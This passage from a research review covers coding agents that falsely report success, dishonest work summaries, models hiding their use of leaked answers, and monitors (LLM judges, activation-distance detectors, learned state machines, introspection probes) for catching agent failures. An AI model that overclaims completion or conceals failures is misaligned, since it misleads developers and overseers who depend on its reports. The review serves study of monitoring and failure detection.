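*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a different branch from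 the one the developer's pull request was following, so the developer still didn't have the changes.

This study is also more encouraging about LLM judges. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the trace that came before it and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then gave the model a procedure for comparing each claim with the trace, along with descriptions of the common ways reports go wrong. Recall rose to 87% and precision to 91%.

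GPT-6 Astra is much newer than Advani's judges, but its task was also easier in an important way. It had to decide whether the trace supported a particular claim, while Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. The annotators excluded any claim that the records couldn't verify or refute, so the scores don't cover cases like the missing refund.

### What the laboratories measure

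AI companies now test some of this before releasing a model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes giving a model the transcript of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asking for a summary. Some requests were neutral and others began by praising the work. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures. To make the test harder, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so rarely, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, gives the card's rates as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

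That is a large improvement, but Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, and it misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The difference is most likely due to the kind of evidence involved. A failing test is printed in the transcript, so the model only has to repeat it. No line in the transcript says that a file was never opened, so the agent has to compare what it did with what it was asked to do. Anthropic's transcripts were also shorter than the ones from real use where it has seen similar failures, and it calls its tests of diligence relatively simple "toy" evaluations.

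The wording of instructions can also affect a model's honesty. In another of Anthropic's tests, models came across leaked answers while solving a problem. When the instructions described using such answers as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention having used them.

Later system cards report mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, finds that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

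Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Forkast describes one of the card's examples, in which an agent edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. After an earlier model, o3, made similar false claims, OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks in training and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the card's advice that users supervise the agent's work, particularly on long coding tasks.

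## Detecting failure from execution traces and internal activations

LLM judges and text classifiers read what an agent wrote. A monitor can also measure properties of the run, such as how many steps it took or how often tools returned errors. If the operator has access to the model itself, the monitor can also read the model's internal activations.

### Length, tool errors and repetition

Run length is the easiest signal to measure. Failed runs tend to be longer because an agent in trouble often keeps trying, but this depends on the task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well run length predicts failure on τ-bench. On airline tasks, longer transcripts predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones and the AUROC was 0.456, so a monitor that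 flagged longer runs would have done worse than chance.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, tested several possible signs of failure on a system of three cooperating agents. The system answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. The harness issued a warning if, for example, an agent repeated an action, stopped finding new information or had several tool failures in a row. It issued warnings in 56 of the 67 runs that ended without a usable answer, but also in 27 of the 98 runs that produced one. The correlation with failure was 0.55 for the presence of any warning, 0.39 for the rate of tool errors and 0.18 for the number of tool calls.

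Some of the runs with warnings recovered. In one, about the butterfat content of ice cream, three attempts to execute code failed, but the evidence the system had collected supported most of its final answer. "Usable" is also a weak standard, because the system applies that label to its own answers. When Li and colleagues had a model grade 30 of the answers labeled usable, it judged 12 correct. The warnings are therefore more useful for finding runs that got stuck than for finding wrong answers.

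Repetition helps detect failure only in agents that fail by trying the same thing again. Such failures are common in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark with unreliable tools, where 48.6% of failed runs kept calling tools intensively without recovering, while 26.7% stopped early or returned an invalid answer. The agent that Naagarajan and Streif tested mostly gave up and passed the customer to a person. A detector found repeated tool calls or transitions in only 27% of the agent's failed runs, compared with 14% of its successful ones.

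### Learned state machines

A run can also be unusual in the order of its steps. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used agents' past runs to build state machines that map which kinds of action follow one another. They reduced each trace to a sequence of activities, such as "search, edit, search, run", and arranged the sequences in a tree. Then they merged all points reached by the same activity, so that every search became one state, and dropped most transitions that occurred only once. Across twelve datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states.

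Such a machine gives a probability for each next step. Let C(q, a) be the number of times activity a followed state q in past runs, C(q) the number of steps of any kind from q, and |A| the number of different activities. Then

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + |A|),

and the surprise of the step is −log₂ P(a | q), measured in bits. Adding 1 to each count keeps the probability of a new step above zero. Suppose there are six activities and that, after 100 searches, the agent opened a file 60 times and submitted its work twice. Opening a file then has a probability of 61/106 and a surprise of 0.8 bits. Submitting has a probability of 3/106 and a surprise of 5.1 bits.

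Checking whether a run fits the state machine did not help, because failed runs also mostly follow permitted steps. Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labelled runs, using the surprise and other features of each state, such as how often the agent visited it and the length of its messages there. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench and 0.799 on runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software. Simple statistics of the same SWE-agent runs, such as length and counts of each activity, reached 0.720. The gap narrowed when logistic regression was used on each set of features, with 0.813 for the state-machine features and 0.793 for the simple statistics, so most of the signal was available without a state machine.

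Cho and colleagues also tried a monitor with two simple rules on runs still in progress. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.904 on SWE-agent. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of them failed.

### Distance from successful runs

To test whether a monitor can detect failures without having seen any, Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs on τ-bench. Their main test has 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024 that succeeded in only 64 of them. Just before each action, they recorded the activations in the model's final layer, a list of d = 4,096 numbers. Using only successful runs, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. If hₜ is the list at step t, its distance from normal is

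zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d.

The formula measures how many standard deviations each number is from its mean, squares these distances, averages the squares and takes the square root. If every number is one standard deviation from its mean, zₜ is 1. With only four numbers, at distances of 1, 1, 1 and 3, zₜ would be √(12/4), or about 1.73. A run's score is its highest zₜ, so one very unusual step is enough to make the whole run suspicious. When the researchers scored a successful run, they left it out of the reference so that it would not be compared against itself.

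The method needs no examples of failure, but someone must still confirm which runs succeeded. The table gives the AUROC of this distance and of other signals on the same runs.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 | not reported | not reported |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
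| Unfamiliar tool sequences | 0.619 | not reported | not reported |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations did best, but the evidence for their advantage is limited. A step count, which requires no access to the model, was nearly as good on the airline tasks. Activations had a clear lead only on the shop tasks, where just 18 of 460 runs succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif's preplanned tests compared activations with transcript length and the text embedding, but not with the step count. When they removed the part of the activation score that transcript length could predict, the score's AUROC fell to 0.679.

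The text embedding turns the agent's messages into a list of numbers and measures how far these are from the numbers for successful runs. Its performance depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs, it scored 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with a local open model, while using activations instead gave 0.781 and 0.810. Text monitors that do well with one simulated customer may therefore do much worse with another, or with real people.

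The judge was a compressed version of Mistral-24B, given a single prompt and no examples. It labeled 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers ranked runs by the probability it assigned to that label. The average probability of failure was 0.955 for successful runs and 0.937 for failed ones. Some τ-bench tasks correctly end without any change to the database, so a successful run can close with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The result agrees with what Advani found for larger judges, but it is weak evidence about current models with detailed instructions, such as the GPT-6 Astra procedure that Yang and colleagues tested.

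Many of the failed runs contained a tool error, so they were not strictly silent failures. Among runs with no tool error (73 failures and 62 successes), the activations had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% CI 0.523 to 0.720). The text embedding scored 0.582, which is within the range expected from chance. The activation result is modest, but it is the more relevant figure for failures that give no outward sign.

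Two cases suggest what the activations pick up. In one, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number it had never looked up, #W0000000. The request read like a normal one, but the activations were far from those of successful runs. In the other, the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a person. The text embedding flagged that run easily, while the activations looked normal. Neither signal would reveal the missing refund, which left no evidence in the trace.

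Naagarajan and Streif also tested agents with calculators on arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure was a confident wrong answer. Activation distance had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81 in seven tests and beat the text embedding in six of them. Scoring a run takes about a millisecond or less. But each new agent or domain needs its own reference set of successful runs, and an agent that rarely succeeds may not produce enough of them.

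### Finding the faulty step

Some monitors also try to identify the step where a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif call a step decisive if it makes the goal unreachable. To find such steps, they first applied the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to obtain the target state. They then replayed each failed run up to every possible stopping point and checked whether the correct actions could still produce that state. The decisive step is the first one after which the correct actions could no longer do so. Cancelling the wrong order might be decisive, but the missing refund has no decisive step because a later refund call could still fix it.

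Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on shop tasks. In the other failures, the agent had stopped too early, so the researchers followed a convention and labelled the point where it gave up, which is usually the last step.

This convention makes it easy to score well without reading anything. A rule that always names the last step was right in 67% of failures by the larger Llama-3.1-70B on airline tasks. For the 8B model, it was right in 88% of failures on airline tasks and 96% on shop tasks. Choosing the step with the most unusual activations was right in 31%, 53% and 12% respectively. Naagarajan and Streif therefore report a method's lift over the best rule that uses only position:

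L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule.

The positional rules always name the first, middle or last step. On airline tasks with the 8B model, activations scored 53%, 35 percentage points below the positional baseline of 88%. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, hardly better than the 42.5% expected from random guessing. The last-step rule's high scores came from how the runs were labelled.

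A judge can be marked wrong under this convention for a reasonable answer. Mistral-24B tended to look for an early cause, and it named the labelled step in 41% of the 8B model's airline failures. After the researchers told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, it named the labelled step in 85%, slightly below the positional rule.

At least one method keeps its advantage after the correction. On one part of Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best published method finds the labelled step 51.6% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. Decisive steps are also much more common in some settings than in others. Replay confirmed them in 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures on the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench, but in only 7.6% of a coding agent's failures.

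### Token uncertainty and Gnosis

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A common measure of its uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08. A monitor can average this over an answer, on the assumption that wrong answers come with more hesitation.

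The assumption holds only in part, because a model can be confidently wrong. Token probabilities are also weak evidence of whether a tool's reply is true. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to different replies, given the tool's expected format. Failed replies stood out as abnormal, but replies in the right format with inconsistent contents did not.

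Gnosis uses far more of what happens inside the model. The method, from *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025), attaches a small network of about 5 million parameters to an LLM and leaves the LLM unchanged. The network's inputs are the LLM's hidden states (the activations in the final layer) and attention maps, both taken over the whole question and answer. The attention maps record how much the LLM drew on each earlier token as it processed each new one.

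Both records grow with the length of the text, so Gnosis first compresses them to a fixed size. It reduces the hidden states to about 192 positions and each attention map to a grid of about 256 by 256. One encoder then summarises the hidden states and another the attention maps, and a final layer combines the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. To train Gnosis, Ghasemabadi and Niu had the LLM answer about 14,000 maths problems, twice each, and 40,000 trivia questions. They checked the answers and adjusted the network to predict which were right. Training took about 12 hours and $25 of computing for their largest model, gpt-oss-20B.

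Across four models, Gnosis scored AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.96 on competition maths. On new trivia questions, it scored 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.79 for token entropy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge that it had not trained on, it scored 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for token entropy. Gnosis also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, in most comparisons, but on gpt-oss-20B's maths answers Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

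Reading the whole answer seems to improve detection. On the smallest model's maths answers, a probe that saw only the activations at the final answer token scored 0.86, while Gnosis scored 0.95. Gnosis came close to its best accuracy after reading 40% of an answer, although it was trained only on complete answers. A version trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on maths answers from a related 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. Gnosis transferred less well between models that wrote in different styles.

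Ghasemabadi and Niu tested Gnosis on questions with fixed answers, not on agents, whose success also depends on what their tools did. They also excluded responses that contained no valid final answer.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can achieve a high AUROC by detecting which tasks are hard rather than which runs are failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two software repairs ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task, because every attempt at the same task gets the same score.

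In general, the overall AUROC is a weighted average,

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross.

A_within compares failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, A_cross compares all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs with the same task and model. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, w was less than 0.07%, so the usual score barely measures whether a monitor can tell a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. On about 80,000 SWE-agent runs, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall.

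Monitors did poorly when the researchers compared attempts at the same task. The researchers rebuilt the state-machine monitor of Cho and colleagues and closely matched its published overall score on complete runs, but after one turn its AUROC within tasks was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes on the activations of two open models averaged 0.509 and 0.513 over the first ten turns. The probes could identify the name of the software project from the activations almost perfectly, which may be how such probes recognise hard tasks.

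The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker models. In SWE-agent runs by Llama models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Across 17 models in another collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Agents that fail less often may also fail in ways that are harder to recognise, though the models also differed in other ways. In simulations on one of the coding collections, stopping suspicious runs early was worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

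These results do not directly contradict those of Naagarajan and Streif, who used a different method to score complete customer-service runs. But their 0.787 also comes from comparing runs of different tasks, so an unknown part of it may reflect how hard the tasks were. Gnosis's scores may also partly reflect difficulty, because they come mostly from comparing answers to different questions.

### Whether a model has access to its own states

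Gnosis is a separate network that learned from correct answers. Its results show that a model's internal states contain information about whether an answer is right, but not that the model can use or report this information. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to states such as their own hunger, because they can tell they are hungry without the outward signs that others need. The corresponding test for an LLM is whether it can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same text could not.

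In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations as it processed the question or a different model's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. One reason is that models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe on one model's activations can also predict whether another model will be correct. On questions where the two models differed, the model's own activations raised the AUROC by only about 0.02 for factual questions and gave no advantage in maths. A model's activations therefore seem to contain a little information about which facts it can recall that another model's activations lack.

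A different model can predict whether an answer is correct better than the model that wrote it. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B did this for Llama3-70B's answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. The visible text can also hold much of the information about correctness found in hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness before the model had stated an answer, with an AUROC of 0.758 from hidden states and 0.641 from a simple word-based classifier. When comparing answers to different questions, a language model trained to read the text predicted correctness about as well as the hidden-state method.

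A model's reports about its own thoughts need a different test, since it can produce plausible ones from the human writing it has read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. In one trial, he found the pattern of activations linked to text in capital letters, added it to Claude's activations and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. Claude reported one related to loudness or shouting. The injection had not yet affected anything Claude had written, so Claude could not have inferred the answer from its own output. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

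Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an agent checking its own work. He inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into Claude's reply, then asked Claude about it. Claude called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude seems to have used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word.

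Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through words the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, but his experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same conditions and also finds that changes inside a model cause changes in its reports.

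Prompt wording can hide a model's ability to detect an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept raised the probability that a model would report detecting one from only 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, that probability rose to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Training can also help. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour.

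Other apparent cases of introspection have simpler explanations. A model can sometimes name its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which the answers followed the style of the text instead of the actual setting, so any reader could make the same guess. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar result for grammar, where models' judgments of sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

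One reason to expect such results, given in the essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, is that models learn mainly by predicting text that others wrote, which gives them little use for knowledge of their own states. A model that can detect one kind of state also may not detect others. It might notice an injected concept, for instance, but not that it has invented an order number. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested eight open models, adds that reporting a change imposed from outside is only indirect evidence about ordinary computation. A November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. An operator would therefore be unwise to rely on an agent's report of its own confidence as the main warning of failure.

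### How many alarms are right

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, falls as failures become rarer, so even a useful monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches half of the failures but also flags 10% of the successful runs. It raises 25 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so its precision is about 21%.

If p is the share of runs that fail, r the monitor's recall and f the share of good runs that it flags, then

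precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

If 1% of runs failed instead of 5%, precision would fall to about 5%. At the original 5% failure rate, catching every failure would raise precision only to 34%, because the 95 false alarms would remain. To make half of its alarms correct without catching more failures, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms to 2.6% of the good runs.

Naagarajan and Streif report the same effect for a detector that combines activations, tool errors and text. It caught 63% of failures when set to flag 10% of good runs. In their tests, where 87% of runs were failures, 98% of the runs it flagged had failed. They calculate that this share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did. Like Advani, they recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first. In the example with 1,000 runs, a person who read the 120 flagged runs would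 find 25 failures, compared with about six in 120 runs chosen at random.

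## From noticing an error to correcting it

A person who reads a flagged run can decide what to do, but many designs respond automatically while the agent is still working. The harness might undo the agent's last action, add a warning to its context or give it a hint. Agents often manage repair, the last of the four links between an error and its correction, without help, so an automatic response is useful only if it works better than letting the agent continue.

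### How agents recover without help

In ReInBench, the dataset in which Duan and colleagues marked errors, agents recovered from 52% of errors overall, but the rate varied widely between agents. On browser and desktop tasks, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9% of its errors, compared with 60.9% for one built on Kimi K2.5 and 45.6% for one built on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 resolved 32.8%, though the annotators may have missed some recoveries because the traces of those tasks contain no screenshots.

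When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps on the browser and desktop tasks and three on the web tasks. In traces that showed the agent recognising its error, it usually did so about one step after the error began. The time from recognition to repair varied more, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps in all.

These timings cover only the errors that agents went on to resolve. The other 678 errors are missing from both the recovery and recognition times, even if an agent noticed them at once. On the browser and desktop tasks, agents eventually resolved 54.8% of their errors, so a median recovery time of two steps guarantees only that they had resolved a little over a quarter of all errors, not half, within two steps.

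Only complete recovery was associated with success. Agents finished the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they resolved every marked error, 18.0% of those in which they resolved some, and 20.6% of those in which they resolved none. These figures are correlations, and easy tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely. Fixing some errors may look no better than fixing none because a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one. The 40% of runs that failed even though agents resolved every marked error may have done so because of errors that left no evidence in the trace.

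Duan and colleagues also suggest that recovering from one error helps an agent with the next. After resolving an error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. But agents may simply find the types of error they have already resolved easier to fix.

Even a resolved error can do some harm, because the failed action and its error message stay in the context. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. They paused runs partway, inserted failed actions with their error messages, and let the agent continue from the same state with the same number of actions left. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, but by 1.9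 to 3.8 points less than the failures did. Deleting the latest failure from runs that already contained one raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. These effects are modest and come from one small model, but they are some reason to build harnesses that remove a failed step rather than just add a warning after it.

### Rolling back and trying again

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) combines detection that needs little compute with this kind of rollback. Its statistical monitors learn what normal runs look like and score a step in about 200 microseconds. But the repairs that raised task success relied on simpler programs. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. On the same runs, these checks caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs,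 while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of those correct runs.

When a check failed, the harness returned the run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. Dubey tested several strategies this way, trying each one three times on each of 55 wrong runs. The table lists the main strategies.

| What the harness added after the rollback | Wrong runs recovered |
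|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain retry) | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, with its values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

A plain retry sometimes works by luck, so a message helps only if it raises the recovery rate above the plain retry's 16%. Dubey compared five strategies with the plain retry, and only naming the failed check kept a significant advantage after correction for the five comparisons. Supplying the values brought no further gain, although 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. Dubey did not test those two strategies against each other, so the gap between 45% and 36% may be chance. Still, there is no sign in these results that more detail leads to more repairs once the agent knows which part of its work to recheck.

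Across all 120 runs, agents completed 52% of tasks without repair and 73% when the harness reported which check had failed, which took roughly one more model call per run. Repair fixed 25 runs and broke none, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs. These counts come from the same runs Dubey inspected when writing the checks, so they slightly overstate how well the checks detect failures. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

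The method suits tasks where the right answer follows from the tool results. In the missing refund case, the agent made the required calls and reported the right amount, so both checks would pass and the harness would not start a repair.

### Natural and planted failures

Most of the mistakes in those repaired runs were the agent's own arithmetic errors. Much other evidence about detection comes from failures that researchers planted, for instance by corrupting a tool's reply or forcing the agent into a loop. Researchers know exactly where a planted failure began, so they can measure how soon a monitor reacts. But a planted failure may be easier to notice than one the agent produces by itself.

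Dubey tested the statistical monitors on both planted and natural failures. Across the sets of real agent runs with planted loops, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops. Dubey then collected 30 runs with nothing planted, using a high temperature so that the agent would make more mistakes, and 11 failed. Seven of these stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that looks for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven. In three others the agent invented a count, and the monitors caught only one of the three. The monitors distinguished natural failures from good runs no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42. Even after recalibration for the higher temperature, one monitor raised false alarms on 36% of the good runs.

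Three invented counts are too few to estimate a detection rate. A follow-up with 55 more runs produced only two fabrications. Dubey had decided beforehand that at least ten were needed, and therefore makes no claim about how well the monitors detect them. When Dubey deliberately provoked fabrications, the programs that recompute totals caught all 26. This is encouraging, but provoked fabrications may differ from those that arise in ordinary use.

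Tests with planted failures can also misrepresent how well repair works. In 25 live runs with five kinds of planted fault, retrying reliably helped only when the agent had drifted from its goal, where it fixed four runs out of five. If a tool was broken, the retry returned the same broken result. Stopping was the useful response in that case, and the harness ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

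Agents without a monitor also struggle to correct their errors. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks so that agents would need to backtrack. For five of six text-based agents, failed runs were on average 2.4 steps longer than successful ones, which suggests that the agents tried to recover and couldn't. In one run, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't try to recover after it submitted a product return and received a forged success reply. It stopped without checking the order.

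Benchmarks for locating errors also rely on planted ones. According to *CatchBench* (2026), which reviews several of these benchmarks, all 12,326 runs in Who&When Pro contain errors that its makers inserted. A monitor's score on such a benchmark doesn't measure how often the monitor would find mistakes an agent makes on its own.

### Working out what went wrong

Dubey's agent could act on the name of a failed check because the check covered one specific requirement. Most monitors report only that a run looks bad, so the agent or another model has to diagnose the problem before anyone can fix it.

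Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis separately from detection in *BenchTrace*. They collected 1,821 agent runs on six kinds of task, from text adventures to travel planning, and annotated the mistakes that caused each failure. They then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether a run contained a failure, at which steps, and what had gone wrong.

Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but a model that always answered yes would probably have scored well too, because the researchers kept only runs that added a new failure to the collection. Both models did much worse on the other two questions. Even when the researchers pointed out the faulty steps, GPT-4.1 named the right type of mistake in only 56% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 45%. Neither model answered all three questions correctly in more than 30% of runs.

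Huang and colleagues then tested whether correctly locating and diagnosing one failure helped an agent avoid a similar one later. The agent learned from a failed run, sometimes followed by unrelated runs, and then started a new task just before the point where the same type of mistake had occurred. For mistakes within a single step, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases if the model had correctly located and diagnosed the earlier one, and in about 40% if it had failed to locate it.

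Agents did worst when the model located the earlier mistake but misdiagnosed it. The model found the right steps in 745 cases, and agents avoided the mistake in 34.6% of them. These include the 363 cases with a correct diagnosis, so the average for the other 382 works out at about 21%. A wrong diagnosis of the right step may lead the agent to change something that was not the problem. This is again a correlation, since some mistakes may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. On maths problems, by contrast, models could often correct a solution once they knew which step was wrong. The difference may arise because an agent's trace does not always show why an action failed.

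The most obvious anomaly in a trace may have nothing to do with the failure. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) analyses 100 failed traces containing 391 errors, of which only a third were root causes. The rest either followed from earlier errors or made their effects worse. The traces also contained 253 anomalies that hadn't contributed to the failure. A harness that rolled back to the first strange-looking step would often restart from the wrong place.

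An agent can fail a task without having made a mistake. In a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that see each task once and write down lessons for later ones. Writing lessons did not consistently improve results on Toolathlon, a varied set of tool-use tasks. Hu then used an automated procedure to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed, comparing the agents' traces with the benchmark's internal files. The audit found problems in the benchmark itself for all 74 tasks, and evidence of a fault in the agent's work for only 35 of them.

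For the other 39 tasks, the audit found nothing the agent should have learned to do differently. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so the audit doesn't estimate how much of Toolathlon is faulty. It also doesn't prove that the faults caused the lack of improvement. But an agent that trusted a score of "failed" on those tasks would try to correct work that may have been sound.

### When intervening helps

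Correcting sound work is also the main danger of acting on a monitor's alarms during a run. Let p be the share of flagged runs that would fail if left alone, which is the monitor's precision. Let r be the share of those failing runs that the intervention repairs, and d the share of the other flagged runs, which would have succeeded, that it spoils. Among flagged runs, the success rate rises by pr and falls by (1 − p)d, so intervening helps when

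pr > (1 − p)d.

The monitor in the earlier example flagged 120 runs out of 1,000, of which 25 were failing, so p is about 0.21. Suppose the intervention repairs 45% of failing runs, as Dubey's did. It then saves about 11 of the 25. If it spoils 10% of the 95 good runs, it loses between nine and ten and comes out slightly ahead. If it spoils 15%, it loses about 14 and does more harm than good. The break-even point is

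d = pr/(1 − p),

or about 12%. At d = 0.10, all this monitoring adds fewer than two successes per 1,000 runs.

Whether intervening helps depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Dubey's statistical monitor would have flagged about 31 failed runs and 11 correct ones, so p, the share of flagged runs that failed, would be 0.74. With the same repair rate, acting on its alarms would have helped even if every interrupted good run had failed, because it would have repaired 33% of the flagged runs (pr) and spoiled at most 26%. If the agent had failed in 5% of runs instead of nearly half, the same monitor would have a p of about 0.14, and intervening would do net harm if it spoiled more than about 7% of the good runs it interrupted. With the programs that recompute totals, every flagged run was wrong, so p was 1 and there were no good runs to spoil.

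### A critic that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure during a run, the harness either undid the latest action and let the agent retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. The team tried each response with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence, giving four combinations. The table gives the success rates on HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from several documents), the GAIA assistant tasks and ALFWorld.

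| Benchmark | Agent's model | Without the critic | With the critic (range of four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
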